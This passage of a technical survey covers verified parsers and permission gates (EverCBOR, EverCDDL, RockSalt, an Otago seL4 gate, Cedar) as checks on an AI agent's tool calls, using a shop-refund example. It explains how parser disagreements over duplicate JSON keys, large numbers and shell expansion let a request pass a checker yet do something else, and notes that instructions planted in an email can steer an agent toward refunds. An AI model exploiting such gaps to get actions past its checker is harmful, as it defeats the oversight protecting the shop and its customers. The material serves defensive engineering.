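| Validate and read a record of eight numbers | 3.33 µs | 1.91 µs | 3.78 µs |
| Write the record | 0.57 µs | 0.23 µs | 0.29 µs |
| Look up keys among 8,000 entries | 138 µs | 282 µs | 306 µs |
| Validate 100 MB of nested lists | 2.67 s | 2.92 s | 2.68 s |
| Read the lists | 4.92 s | 2.91 s | 2.68 s |
| Write the lists | 2.06 s | 0.75 s | 1.23 s |

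Lookups are fast because the keys are sorted and the library can compare their bytes directly. Reading nested lists is slow because the code goes through each inner list a second time to find where the next one starts. The verified code takes about 1.8 times as long to read the lists as the faster of the other two libraries, and about 2.7 times as long to write them. It is no slower at validating them, and validation is most of a gatekeeper's work.

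Ramananandro and colleagues also describe EverCBOR's memory use as competitive but give no figures. The claim is plausible, since the parser allocates no heap memory and copies only a small, fixed amount of data per call.

### Ambiguous schemas

CBOR itself doesn't specify what a refund should contain. For that, developers write a schema in CDDL (Concise Data Definition Language), and EverCDDL generates a verified parser and serializer from it. But CDDL allows ambiguous schemas, such as this one:

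```
refund = { 1 => uint, * (uint => any) }
```

Entry 1 holds the amount, a non-negative whole number. The rest allows any number of further entries with numbered keys, so that later versions can add fields. Because 1 is also a numbered key, a program could set the amount to 2500 and also put 9900 under key 1 among the further entries. No valid CBOR message can contain both, so the serializer could not write a correct message.

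EverCDDL rejects the schema. Replacing the first arrow with a colon repairs it:

```
refund = { 1 : uint, * (uint => any) }
```

In CDDL the colon is a "cut", which means that no other part of the schema may match key 1. If the key's value is anything other than a non-negative whole number, the whole message is invalid. EverCDDL excludes key 1 from the further entries.

For every schema that passes its checks, EverCDDL guarantees that the parser and serializer are inverses and that no two CBOR items give the same value. It doesn't accept recursive schemas, because their validators would need a stack that grows with the input. Some standards use recursion only two or three levels deep, so a developer can write out each level separately in the schema.

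### Signing messages and starting devices safely

The team tested EverCDDL on COSE (CBOR Object Signing and Encryption), a standard for signed messages that digital vaccine certificates use. The standard describes its formats in English and adds a CDDL schema for guidance. While writing the verified version, the team found two places where the schema did not match the text. For example, the text forbids two particular header entries from appearing together, but the schema allowed it.

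The resulting program signs and checks messages with a verified cryptography library. Beyond parsing, its proof shows that the program returns a message's contents only if the signature is valid for the given key. Signing takes 53.3 microseconds, compared with 39.0 for a version that combines the generated C code with OpenSSL. Checking takes 58.2 microseconds, compared with 99.6. Parsing takes only 2.4 microseconds, so these differences come mostly from the cryptography. The program accepts only deterministic CBOR, so it rejects some valid COSE messages from other software.

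The second application is the DICE Protection Environment (DPE), a standard that lets a device prove which software it loaded at startup. All of the standard's message schemas had the same ambiguity as the refund example, and the team fixed them by adding colons. They then connected the parsers to an existing verified DPE program and proved that whenever its signing function reports success, the output contains a correct signature of the data in the request. A proof that covers both the parser and the application can rule out type confusions like OpenSSL's.

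### Other verified parsers

ARMOR (2024) verifies a certificate parser together with chain validation, which links a website's certificate to an authority the program already trusts. Its developers wrote a separate specification of which bytes represent which value and proved the code against it. Narcissus (2019) also starts from a separate specification, which can allow several encodings of one value. This suits Protocol Buffers, but Ramananandro and colleagues note that Narcissus does not prove non-malleability.

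Vest, from 2025, generates parsers in Rust and verifies them with Verus, a verification tool for Rust. It also addresses timing leaks, which EverParse's general guarantees don't cover, but it does not support recursive formats.

Other work starts from grammars and is better suited to text. In 2012, Jourdan, Pottier and Leroy verified a program that checks the output of an ordinary parser generator for LR(1) grammars, which a parser can process from left to right by looking one symbol ahead. The checker rejects any parser that does not match its grammar, so nobody has to trust the generator. CompCert, a verified C compiler, uses a parser checked in this way. CoStar, from 2021, handles any context-free grammar without left recursion, where no rule can begin with itself. It finds a correct parse tree whenever one exists and reports whether the input is ambiguous.

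All of these tools also depend on the compiler for their output language:

| Tool | Format | Property proved | Output | Other trusted parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASN1★ | ASN.1 DER | At most one encoding per value | OCaml | F*, Z3, translation to OCaml, rewritten definitions |
| VUPER | ASN.1 UPER | Round trip in both directions, weaker for unknown extensions | OCaml | Rocq, translation to OCaml, a buffer library, the ASN.1 compiler |
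| EverCBOR | Deterministic CBOR | Exactly one encoding per item, memory safety | C or Rust | F*, Z3, KaRaMeL, the team's reading of the standard |
| EverCDDL | CBOR with a schema | Unambiguous schema, round trip, memory safety | C or Rust | The same as EverCBOR |
| ARMOR | X.509 certificates | Parser and chain validation match a specification | Haskell | The proof assistant Agda, translation to Haskell |
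| Narcissus | Binary formats | Parser and serializer match a shared specification | OCaml | Rocq, translation to OCaml |
| Vest | Binary formats without recursion | Round trip in both directions | Rust | Verus, Z3 |
| Validated LR(1) | LR(1) grammars | Parser accepts exactly what the grammar allows | OCaml | Rocq, translation to OCaml |
| CoStar | Grammars without left recursion | Correct parse tree whenever one exists, detection of ambiguity | OCaml | Rocq, translation to OCaml |

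## Reading an agent's action: JSON, commands and free text

Most of these tools handle binary formats, but agents mostly act through text. Verified parsers for JSON exist, but their proofs guarantee less than the shop's refund checker needs, because the JSON standard doesn't define what some valid messages mean. For shell commands and SQL, even a correct parser can't determine from the text alone what a command will do.

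Under the Model Context Protocol, the refund request travels inside a larger message. The protocol uses JSON-RPC, a convention for calling functions on another machine. Without its optional fields, the message looks like this:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "refund",
            "arguments": {"order": 48213, "amount": 2500}}}
```

The `method` field gives the kind of request, and the `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. Several programs parse this request in turn. The software that runs the model first finds the tool call in the model's output, and then the checker and the server parse the JSON. If one of the arguments is a shell command or a database query, another program parses that string by different rules.

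### What the JSON standard leaves open

Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, the current internet standard, only recommends that the names within an object be unique. If a name occurs twice, many programs keep the last value, some report an error, and others return every pair. Suppose the shop's checker receives these arguments:

```
{"order": 48213, "amount": 2500, "amount": 250000}
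```

The checker uses a parser that returns every pair, and it takes the first amount, $25.00. This is less than the price of the lamp, so the checker approves the refund. The payment system keeps the last amount and sends $2,500. Neither program violates the standard. The security firm Bishop Fox also used payment processing as an example when it surveyed 49 JSON parsers for inconsistencies.

In October 2025, a reader reported that the recommendation to use unique names contradicts ECMA-404, a second JSON standard that is meant to define the same language but doesn't require unique names. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) records that the report was rejected the next day. A recommendation doesn't change which messages are valid, so the two grammars can still match.

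Programs can disagree about numbers because each may set its own limits on their size and precision. Many store every number in a 64-bit floating-point format, so programs can rely on agreeing about whole numbers only up to 2⁵³ − 1, or about nine quadrillion. A program that uses this format would read order 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992, which could be another customer's order.

The same text can also be written in several ways, because JSON lets a sender replace any character with a numeric code. The name `amount` can be written in 216 ways, and a program that compares names before decoding them may treat two of these as different fields. The standard also allows parsers to accept input that is not valid JSON.

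In *Cross-Language Differential Testing of JSON Parsers*, Möller, Weißberg and colleagues (2024) tested how often such differences occur among 22 popular parsers from five programming languages. They generated valid JSON messages for 24 hours. Each parser read a message and wrote it out again, and the researchers compared the outputs, ignoring differences only in spelling.

The researchers collected 29,266 messages that the parsers did not all read the same way. Many of these messages exposed the same few quirks, so the total is a poor measure of how many flaws there are. They sorted the differences into eight classes, and most pairs of parsers disagreed in at least one. Parsers written in the same language agreed no more often than parsers written in different languages. One of Google's parsers, gson, drops any field with the value `null`, which is documented behaviour but could make the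 next program fall back on an unsafe default. But eight of the parsers agreed with one another throughout, so programmers can avoid most of these differences.

Attackers have exploited repeated names before, according to Go (2025), in which the developers of the Go programming language explain why parsers should reject them by default. Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide* describes a new JSON package in Go 1.27 that rejects repeated names by default. The old package accepts them and will remain available indefinitely, because existing programs may depend on its behaviour. Two Go programs can therefore still read the refund differently.

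Agent software has also had parsing flaws. OSV's *GHSA-wvj2-96wp-fq3f* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail* describe one, published on 26 February 2026, in how the Model Context Protocol's Go toolkit read messages before version 1.3.1.

### Stricter JSON

*The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015) defines a stricter subset of JSON that removes most of the ambiguity. I-JSON forbids repeated names, and programs must decode names before comparing them. It also requires a single character encoding and discourages numbers that the 64-bit floating-point format can't hold. The refund with two amounts is not valid I-JSON, so a checker that enforces I-JSON will reject it before it reaches the payment system, even if the payment system would have accepted it. Möller and colleagues also recommend stricter rules of this kind.

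I-JSON still allows many spellings of the same refund, since the sender can reorder the fields or add spaces. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, published as RFC 8785 in 2020, permits only one. It removes optional spaces, sorts the names, and fixes how to write each number and string. This shortens the original request from 65 bytes to 59:

```
{"arguments":{"amount":2500,"order":48213},"name":"refund"}
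```

Programs mainly use canonical JSON for signatures and hashes. Deterministic CBOR has the same advantage, with a machine-checked proof.

A schema specifies what a message may contain. *Validation of Modern JSON Schema* (Attouche, Baazizi and colleagues, 2023) calls JSON Schema the de facto standard language for this. The shop's schema could require both fields, restrict them to whole numbers and forbid any others. But a schema validator normally checks a parser's output, not the original text. If the parser has discarded one of two amounts, the validator can't detect that there was a second.

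Since 2019, JSON Schema has allowed a reference to point to different definitions depending on how the validator reached it. Attouche and colleagues proved that this makes validation PSPACE-complete, so the time needed can probably grow exponentially with the size of the schema. For any fixed schema, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the message. The shop's own short schema is therefore safe, but a client that accepts schemas from unknown tool servers should limit what those schemas may contain.

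| Problem | JSON Schema | I-JSON | Canonical JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated names | Usually undetected, because the parser runs first | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Numbers beyond floating-point precision | Can set a range, if the parser hasn't already rounded them | Discouraged | Forbidden |
| Several spellings of one value | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Missing fields or wrong types | Detected | Allowed | Allowed |

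### What verified JSON parsers prove

The project *fstar json parser* has a JSON parser with a correctness proof in F*. The proof shows that every string the parser accepts is well-formed JSON, and that every well-formed string generated from a parse tree produces a matching tree. The parser therefore accepts exactly the valid strings, which is stricter than the standard, which allows extensions. The theorem is about strings of characters, so it doesn't cover the code that converts network bytes into characters.

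The refund with two amounts is valid JSON, so this parser must accept it. The parse tree contains both amounts, and the theorem does not determine which one counts. *Theory Json_Parser*, a JSON parser in the proof assistant Isabelle, likewise represents an object as a list of names and values. Two programs using this parser could issue different refunds if one searched the list from the front and the other from the back. To prevent this, the specification must either ban repeated names or define which value to use.

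No context-free grammar can ban duplicate names in a JSON object if the names can be arbitrary. A later version of CoStar, a verified parser, lets a grammar include extra conditions of this kind. A grammar for a single tool can avoid the problem by listing the tool's few known names in each permitted sequence, of which there are two for `order` and `amount`.

Many parsers also rely on a lexer, which first divides the text into units such as numbers, strings and brackets. A mistake in the lexer would give even a correct parser the wrong input. *Coqlex* (2023) presents a generator for verified lexers and includes JSON among its examples. The generator takes input in a notation close to that of the usual unverified tools. An earlier verified generator, Verbatim++, couldn't skip spaces or comments, which made it awkward to use for JSON.

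### Forcing the model to write valid JSON

Developers can also prevent malformed tool calls as the model writes them. A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it picks one. In constrained decoding, this software sets the probability of every token that would break a given grammar to zero and picks from the rest.

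Suppose the model has written `"amount": ` and the grammar requires a whole number next. The model gives `2500` a probability of 0.5, an opening quotation mark 0.3 and the word `about` 0.2. The software rules out the last two, leaving only `2500`. Checking the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow. Willard and Louf showed in 2023 how to work out in advance which tokens each position in a simple grammar allows, so the software only has to look them up.

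Constraining the model's output to a grammar makes tool calls more reliable, and a grammar that allows `amount` only once prevents the model from repeating it. But the checker has no way to tell whether a message was produced under that constraint. Someone who can reach the checker directly can send a message that no model wrote, and a developer may have turned the constraint off. Even with the constraint on, the model may reach its length limit and stop halfway through the JSON. The constraint also runs inside the software that serves the model, which is large and usually unverified. A separate parser covers all of these cases because its result depends only on the bytes it receives.

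The grammar also does not ensure that the refund is justified. If the model would otherwise have asked the customer a question, but the grammar permits only a tool call, the model has to fill in some amount. Sigdel and Baral treat constrained generation, like prompting, as a useful addition that does not replace enforcement by the surrounding system.

### Why shell commands are hard to check

Many coding agents have a tool that accepts a shell command, the kind of text a person types into a terminal. To a JSON parser, the command is just a string. Suppose an agent at the shop wants to delete temporary files:

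```
rm "$EXPORTS"/*.tmp
```

The shell replaces `$EXPORTS` with the current value of a variable and `*.tmp` with the names of all matching files. It then starts `rm`, which might delete nothing, or a thousand files from the wrong folder, depending on the variable and the folder's contents at that moment. `rm` could also be a different program if someone has changed where the shell looks for programs. A checker that only reads the command can't determine which files will be deleted or which program will run. It could look up the variable and the files, but they might change before the command runs. This is similar to a double fetch, with the file system in place of shared memory.

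How a shell divides a command into its parts can depend on earlier commands, because an alias can replace a word with other text before the shell parses it. Régis-Gianas, Jeannerod and Treinen encountered this problem when they built Morbig, a parser that analyses shell scripts without running them, in 2018. They also found that the grammar in the POSIX shell standard is ambiguous, so Morbig handles only a well-defined subset of the language. They kept the code close to the standard so that experts could compare the two, but they did not prove the parser correct.

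In 2020, Greenberg and Blatt published Smoosh, a formal definition of what POSIX shell commands do, which can also run as a shell. In their tests, it followed the POSIX standard more closely than seven existing shells, including dash, whose parser it uses. A checker could use such a definition to work out what a command would do, but it would need to know the starting state and have a specification of every program the command starts, such as `rm`.

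SQL, the usual language for database queries, has a more regular grammar, but its effects depend on stored data in the same way. A command that marks all of one customer's orders as refunded may change one order or a hundred. The database may also have triggers, which are commands it runs automatically after a change.

Checkers often search for suspicious text instead. Yuan and colleagues compare the arguments of each tool call with 22 patterns, such as ones typical of SQL or shell attacks. In their test, the system blocked all 48 attacks and six of 500 harmless calls. All six were SQL queries that used `OR`, an ordinary keyword that also appears in many attacks. The researchers selected the attacks from known techniques, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the system would block new ones, which they acknowledge it may miss.

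Programs in a general-purpose language like Python are even harder to check. Mathematicians have proved that no checker can decide for every program whether it will ever perform a particular action. A checker can still be safe if it rejects every program it can't analyse, but it will also reject many harmless ones.

### Typed tools, shared parsers and refusals

One way to avoid these problems is to give the agent narrow tools with typed fields. Sigdel and Baral's sample policy for file tools allows a call only if the path lies within the agent's workspace, so it blocks even outside paths that nobody thought to forbid. Their shell policy forbids a few listed patterns and limits the agent to ten calls a minute, so it can miss dangerous commands that aren't on the list. The file policy can also fail, because a link inside the workspace can lead outside it.

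The same approach works for databases. Instead of letting the agent write SQL, the shop can offer a tool that takes an order number and runs a fixed query. If the database receives the number separately from the query, the number can't change what the query does. But someone has to build a tool for every task the agent might need.

Sharing one parser between the checker and the tool addresses the disagreements over JSON. Both programs need the same version and settings, and must look up fields in the same way. If the shared parser misreads an amount, the checker at least evaluates the refund that the payment system will pay. But the payment system often belongs to another company, which will use its own parser. Möller and colleagues mention research on the opposite approach, where running several different parsers on the same input made programs more resilient to parsing errors. This can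 expose a faulty parser in the checker, but it doesn't show how the payment system will read the message.

The strictest option is to refuse free-form commands, as LeanGuard, a policy checker for agents, does with shell commands. A support agent loses little, because refunds and order lookups fit into typed fields. But coding agents have to run builds and tests, and even a tool that takes no arguments and only runs the project's tests will execute whatever code the agent has just written.

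## Permission checks written as verified parsers

Web browsers had to handle untrusted code long before coding agents did. Google's Chrome browser once had a feature called Native Client, which let websites run machine code directly on a visitor's processor. Before starting a program, Native Client checked that it would stay inside a sandbox, where it could use only its own part of memory, could not call the operating system, and could contact the browser only through fixed entry points. A contest run by Google showed that early versions of the checker had bugs that attackers could exploit.

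*RockSalt*, by Morrisett, Tan and colleagues (2012), presented a new checker with a machine-checked proof. The checker is essentially a parser for safe programs. Its grammar covers only machine code that obeys the sandbox's rules, and it rejects everything else. In September 2026, researchers in New Zealand applied a similar idea to web requests, so that a request parses only if its sender is authorised to make it.

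### Machine code that obeys a sandbox

Instructions for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, vary in length, up to 15 bytes, and nothing marks where one ends and the next begins. If a program jumps into the middle of an instruction, the processor reads different instructions from the same bytes. A checker that reads the program only from the start could therefore approve one set of instructions while the processor runs another, which is a parser disagreement between the checker and the processor.

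Native Client avoided the problem by accepting only code in a restricted style, which a modified compiler produced. Every 32nd byte had to start an instruction. If a jump calculated its destination while the program ran, the instruction just before it had to round that destination down to a multiple of 32. Jumps with a fixed destination had to land at the start of an instruction.

RockSalt compares the bytes at its current position with three patterns: a harmless instruction that doesn't jump, a jump to a fixed destination, and a rounding instruction followed directly by its jump. If one matches, RockSalt moves past those bytes and tries again; otherwise it rejects the program. At the end, it confirms that an instruction starts at every fixed destination and every 32nd byte. The patterns are regular expressions, so RockSalt only has to look up each step in a table, and the largest table has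 61 states.

To prove this method safe, Morrisett and colleagues wrote a model of the processor in Rocq (then called Coq) that decodes more than 130 instructions and defines the effects of more than 70. They then proved that an accepted program can never change its own code or write outside its own data, provided the browser loads its code and data into separate parts of memory.

One step was to show that no sequence of bytes stands for two different instructions. The first attempt failed because of a one-bit error in copying from Intel's manual. The error affected a rarely used form of a common instruction, and tests on more than ten million instructions did not reveal it.

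The proof covers the Rocq version of the checker, which is about 80 lines long. Morrisett and colleagues translated it into C by hand and tested the translation but did not verify it. The C version agreed with Google's checker on more than 2,000 generated programs. It checked a program compiled from about 200,000 lines of C in 0.24 seconds, while Google's took 0.90 seconds. An earlier verified checker, for Arm processors, took about two and a half hours to check 300 instructions. RockSalt does not support floating-point instructions, and its processor model leaves out interrupts and programs that run on several processors at once.

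RockSalt rejects all code outside the restricted style, including harmless programs from an ordinary compiler. Its guarantee also covers only the sandbox, so an accepted program can still calculate the wrong refund.

### Correct rules, misread requests

*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, by three researchers at the University of Otago, starts from flaws in firewalls and gateways, which decide what requests may enter a network or reach a management page. In four cases the rules were correct, but the code that enforced them misread requests:

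| Flaw | Product | Mistake in the code |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-11816 | OPNsense firewall | Looked for a permitted page's name anywhere in the address instead of comparing the whole address |
| CVE-2024-0012 | Palo Alto Networks firewalls | Trusted a header, which any sender can write, as evidence of a login |
| CVE-2025-0108 | Palo Alto Networks firewalls | Two components interpreted the same address differently |
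| CVE-2025-20362 | Cisco firewalls | Misinterpreted addresses, which let senders reach restricted pages without logging in |

The Cisco flaw bypassed the fix for a 2018 flaw in the same component. Four selected cases don't show how common such mistakes are, but two of these companies specialise in network equipment and still made them more than once. The Otago team concluded that a permission check needs the same discipline as a parser, and they wrote theirs as a parser in EverParse's 3D language.

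### A decision in 75 bytes

Each user session has a role and a scope. The roles are ranked, with 0 for no role, 1 for an operator and 2 for an administrator. The scope is a set of up to 16 separate permissions, such as reading sensors or changing the configuration. A rule names one path (the part of a web address after the site's name), the methods it allows, a minimum role and the permissions it requires. The method of a web request says what kind of operation it is, such as GET to read a page or POST to submit data. The gate accepts a request under this condition:

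```
accept:   count < 50
          and (rule 1 matches or ... or rule 8 matches)

a rule matches if
          the request's path is the rule's path
          and the rule allows the request's method
          and the session's role >= the rule's minimum role
          and the session's scope includes all required permissions
```

The count is the number of requests the session has made in the current 60-second window, including this one and any that the gate refused. The fiftieth request in a window therefore fails, regardless of the rules.

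A separate program called the extractor, which the team verified in F*, first converts the text of each request into binary. It compares the path byte for byte with a fixed list and replaces it with a number if it matches an entry. Otherwise, it returns "not found". The extractor never normalizes addresses, so it has no normalization rules that another component could apply differently. A page with two valid addresses therefore needs an entry for each. The role, scope and count come from a login service and a request counter, not from the request, so a forged header cannot change them.

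The gate then arranges all the information in 75 bytes:

| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 | The session's role |
| 1 | The count |
| 2–3 | The session's scope |
| 4–67 | Eight rules of eight bytes each |
| 68–71 | The requested path, as a number |
| 72 | The requested method |
| 73 | A dummy byte for the rate limit |
| 74 | A dummy byte for the rules |

The two dummy bytes only carry conditions on the other fields. The line for byte 73 is `UINT8 _rate_ok { rate_count < 50 }`. This byte can have any value, but the validator accepts it only if the count is below 50. The validator accepts byte 74 only if at least one of the eight rules matches. The 75 bytes are therefore valid exactly when the request is authorised.

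The rules are part of the validator's input, so one proof covers every possible set of rules. An administrator can replace a rule while the system is running without redoing the proof, and a second validator checks such updates. Adding a path requires running EverParse again, but Z3 then does the proof automatically. New kinds of conditions require new proofs.

Unused rule slots contain the path number `0xDEADDEAD`, which the extractor never assigns to a request, so the path comparison for an empty slot always fails, whatever else the slot contains. If all eight slots are empty, the gate refuses every request. The gate doesn't need the usual "otherwise, refuse" at the end of the check, which a programmer could forget to write.

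### An administrator and an operator

The Otago team's example protects the path `/api/policy`, which has the number `0x44444444`, with two rules:

| Rule | Methods | Minimum role | Required permission | Bytes in its slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GET and POST | Administrator | Change the configuration | `44 44 44 44 03 02 04 00` |
| 2 | GET | Operator | Read sensors | `44 44 44 44 01 01 01 00` |

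Each method and permission has its own bit. GET is 1 and POST is 2, so a rule that allows both has the value 3. Reading sensors is 1, writing to them is 2 and changing the configuration is 4. The administrator has all three permissions (7), and the operator has the first two (3).

When the administrator sends a POST request to this path, rule 1 matches because the paths are equal, the rule allows POST, the role of 2 meets the minimum of 2, and 7 includes the required 4.

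Suppose the operator sends the same request, as the twelfth in the current window. The 75 bytes start with `01 0C 03 00`, for the role, count and scope, and end with `44 44 44 44 02 00 00`. Rule 1 fails because the operator's role is too low, and it would also fail because the scope, 3, does not include 4. Rule 2 fails because it allows only GET. The other six slots are empty, so no rule matches and the validator rejects the request.

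If the operator sends a GET request instead, byte 72 changes from `02` to `01`. Rule 2 now matches, and the validator accepts the request.

### Which parts have a proof

The 3D description is 245 lines long, and EverParse turns it into almost 4,000 lines of C. As with any 3D description, F* and Z3 prove that the C validator accepts exactly the bytes that meet the conditions. F* verifies the extractor separately, in about ten seconds.

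These machine-checked proofs concern bytes at particular positions, not roles and paths. The Otago team connected the two on paper by substituting the layout (byte 0 is the role, byte 1 is the count, and so on) into the conditions to obtain the decision function. The argument is short and easy to follow, but no proof assistant has checked it. The theorem that a gate whose slots are all empty refuses everything also has only a paper proof.

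Unverified C code copies the extractor's results and the rules into the 75 bytes. It only copies fields to fixed positions, so a reviewer can compare it with the layout line by line. But the proof does not cover this code. If it swapped the bytes for the allowed methods and the minimum role, for example, the validator would correctly enforce the wrong rule. A rule that allows only administrators (2) to read a page (GET, 1) would then allow operators (1) to submit data to it (POST, 2), if they had the required permission. The team wrote 46 tests that cover this code. *PulseParse*, the newer library for nested data, could in principle replace it with verified code, but that would take more manual proof work.

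The login service is also unverified, although it uses a verified cryptography library. If the service gave an operator the administrator's role, the gate would treat the operator as an administrator. The software that decrypts incoming requests is unverified too, and it runs before the extractor. An attacker who took over the decryption software could presumably copy an administrator's login token and send requests that the gate would accept.

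*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* lists nine assumptions. The last three concern seL4, the operating system kernel under the gate:

| Assumption | Reason to accept it |
|---|---|
| No real path has the number that marks an empty slot | F* proves this for the extractor's output |
| The copying code puts each field in the right place | Review and tests |
| EverParse, F* and Z3 work correctly | Peer review and industrial use |
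| The C compiler translates the validator correctly | Most verified software assumes this |
| The processor stores the lowest byte of a number first | x86 processors do |
| Permissions are independent of one another | The system's designers must ensure it |
| seL4's specification captures the intended isolation | No proof can fully establish this |
| The hardware works correctly | No proof covers the physical machine |
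| seL4's unverified start-up code, drivers and platform code work correctly | Review and tests |

Permissions must be independent because the gate compares each one separately. If permission to change the configuration should include permission to read it, the designers have to state that explicitly.

### Making the gate unavoidable

Even a perfect validator has no effect on requests that never reach it. The Otago team relies on seL4 to send every request through the gate and to protect the gate from tampering, both of which Anderson required of a reference monitor.

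A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it leaves file systems, networking and drivers to ordinary programs. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the kernel has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code.

A program on seL4 can use a piece of memory or a communication channel only if it holds a capability for it, a permission that the kernel stores and programs cannot forge. Heiser gives the example of several untrusted components that each have a channel only to one trusted component, such as a firewall, so they can communicate only through it. The Otago system has eight components connected this way. The network software can reach the extractor but not the application, so every request must pass the gate. The extractor also destroys the original text of each request, so no later component can interpret the address differently.

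The first proof that seL4's C code matches its specification was finished in July 2009 and took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of code. Later proofs for some processors show that seL4 can prevent programs from changing one another's data (integrity) or learning it without permission (confidentiality). Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on seL4's proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors on 21 August 2026.

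The Otago system, however, runs on x86. For 64-bit x86, the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists only the proof that the code matches its specification, not the integrity or confidentiality proofs. It does not list 32-bit x86. The Otago team acknowledges that its system is not a fully verified configuration of seL4. The isolation that prevents the gate from being bypassed therefore has weaker support than seL4's reputation might suggest.

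Even the fully verified configurations depend on assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 1,200 lines of start-up code, about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, and the hardware. The proofs also assume that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. Many devices, including most network cards, can write to memory directly, so the Foundation says the proofs apply only if the drivers for these devices are verified. The Otago system's network driver, which the team wrote with help from Claude, is unverified. The team describes it as confined by seL4, but seL4's proofs alone don't establish that.

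Flaws in seL4 show why these assumptions matter. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a fix for a flaw on 32-bit Arm that let some programs crash the whole system. The flaw affected even verified configurations, because the proofs assume that the kernel manages the processor's cache correctly. The release also fixed a flaw that could let an attacker run code inside the kernel, but only in an unverified x86 configuration for virtual machines. Several of the problems fixed in the release were discovered during work on new proofs.

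According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of code that the proofs do not cover. Anthropic reported some of the problems. None of these findings contradicts a theorem about seL4, but bugs in unproven code can still let an attacker crash a system.

The same gate could run on Linux with Linux's own sandboxing. The proof about the validator would still apply, but the isolation would depend on a far larger kernel. The Otago team did not test this setup.

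### Rules, memory and speed

On a recent Intel processor, the validator took at most 17 nanoseconds to check a request against eight rules. The permission check itself takes almost no time, although this figure excludes the network, decryption and login service. Cedar, a richer policy language whose developers test its engine against a formal model, takes about 4 to 11 microseconds on more complicated kinds of rules.

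The proof limits the number of rules more than the running time does. Z3 has to reason about all the rules in a validator together, and its memory use grows much faster than the number of rules:

| Rules in one validator | Time for Z3 | Peak memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 s | 1,010 |
| 8 | 19 s | 1,341 |
| 16 | 76 s | 7,162 |
| 24 | 252 s | 21,705 |
| 32 | Stopped after about 525 s | Exceeded the 24 GiB available |

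The team therefore also tried dividing the rules into groups of eight, each with its own validator. A request is authorised if any group accepts it and the count is below the limit. With 512 rules, in 64 groups, the proofs took about 17 minutes in total, and a decision took at most 992 nanoseconds. With 2,048 rules, the proofs took 65 minutes, and a decision took almost four microseconds.

The code that combines the groups' answers is unverified. The Otago team argues that an error there could cause wrong refusals but never wrong approvals. That seems too strong, since faulty code could also report an approval when every group has refused. The team treats the divided version as an experiment, and the gate that runs on seL4 has eight rules.

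To see whether such a simple language is useful, the team compared it with the access rules of OPNsense 19.1.7, the firewall with the flawed address comparison. OPNsense has 201 address patterns, many with wildcards such as `api/firewall/*`, which covers every page in that section. Replacing the wildcards with the pages they stood for gave 420 separate paths, which fit into 512 slots. The language can therefore express the paths of a real firewall, although nobody has run the whole set on seL4.

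The language has no wildcards because a wildcard can match text of any length, and a 3D validator cannot go back and try a different match. Leaving them out also removes a source of errors, since OPNsense had a second flaw in the code that expanded wildcards. But developers must then list the exact path of each new page and rebuild the gate, whereas a wildcard would cover new pages automatically. The team compares this work to an ordinary firmware update.

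The team ran 391 tests, and all passed. Seven of them sent requests through the complete system on an emulated computer. These tests support the design, but they provide little evidence of how well it would resist attacks when running on real hardware.

### Web requests and tool calls

*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* is about web requests, not AI agents. Its method depends on features that agents' tool calls often lack. Most importantly, the key information must be short and in a fixed position.

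The gate does not check the body of a request, which contains the submitted data. The extractor copies up to 1,361 bytes of the body for the application and checks only its length. Suppose the shop's support agent requests refunds by sending a POST request to `/api/refund`, with the order number and the amount in the body. The gate can check that the agent may request refunds, but not the amount, because refunds of $25 and $2,500 produce the same 75 bytes.

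The team expects its method to extend to other protocols whose security-relevant fields have fixed positions. A refund comes close, because an order number and an amount are both numbers of limited size, and 3D can express a condition like `amount <= paid`. A shell command or the text of an email has no such fields. File paths are also difficult. Sigdel and Baral's file policy allows any path within the agent's workspace, including paths to files that don't exist yet, and nobody can list all of those paths in advance.

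An agent's tools can also change more often than a firewall's pages. The agent may connect to a new server that publishes its own tools, each of which would need an entry in the gate's fixed list before the agent could use it. Maintaining that list is reasonable for a support agent with four or five tools, but awkward for a general assistant.

The role is also less informative for an agent. On a firewall's management page, the role shows what the person who logged in may do. A support agent usually logs in once and keeps the same role, whether it is acting on a customer's honest complaint or on instructions someone planted in an email. If the role permits refunds, the gate will accept a refund request in either case.

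## Policy checkers for agents' tool calls and what each has proved

To tell those two refunds apart, a checker needs facts that the request does not contain. The shop's database records who bought order 48213 and what they paid. A log of earlier events shows whether the agent has already refunded the order, or has just read an email from a stranger. A consent record shows whether the customer agreed to this refund. A policy engine combines these facts with the parsed request and applies the shop's rules.

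A policy engine relies on other software for the facts it uses to make decisions. If one of those facts is wrong, the engine can make a wrong decision even though every theorem about it holds. The theorems about the policy engines Cedar and LeanGuard show that each engine correctly applies whatever rules it receives. The theorems about a third system, Tether, also show that one particular set of rules prevents certain kinds of harm.

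### Cedar's model and its engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. *Cedar* (2024) describes a design that aims to be easy to read, fast, and simple enough for other software to analyse. The shop could write two rules:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 10000 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
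when { context.orderAgeInDays > 90 };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is what the request would act on. The first rule permits refunds of up to $100, and the second forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. A similar example from AWS lets one agent make refunds of less than $500. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does.

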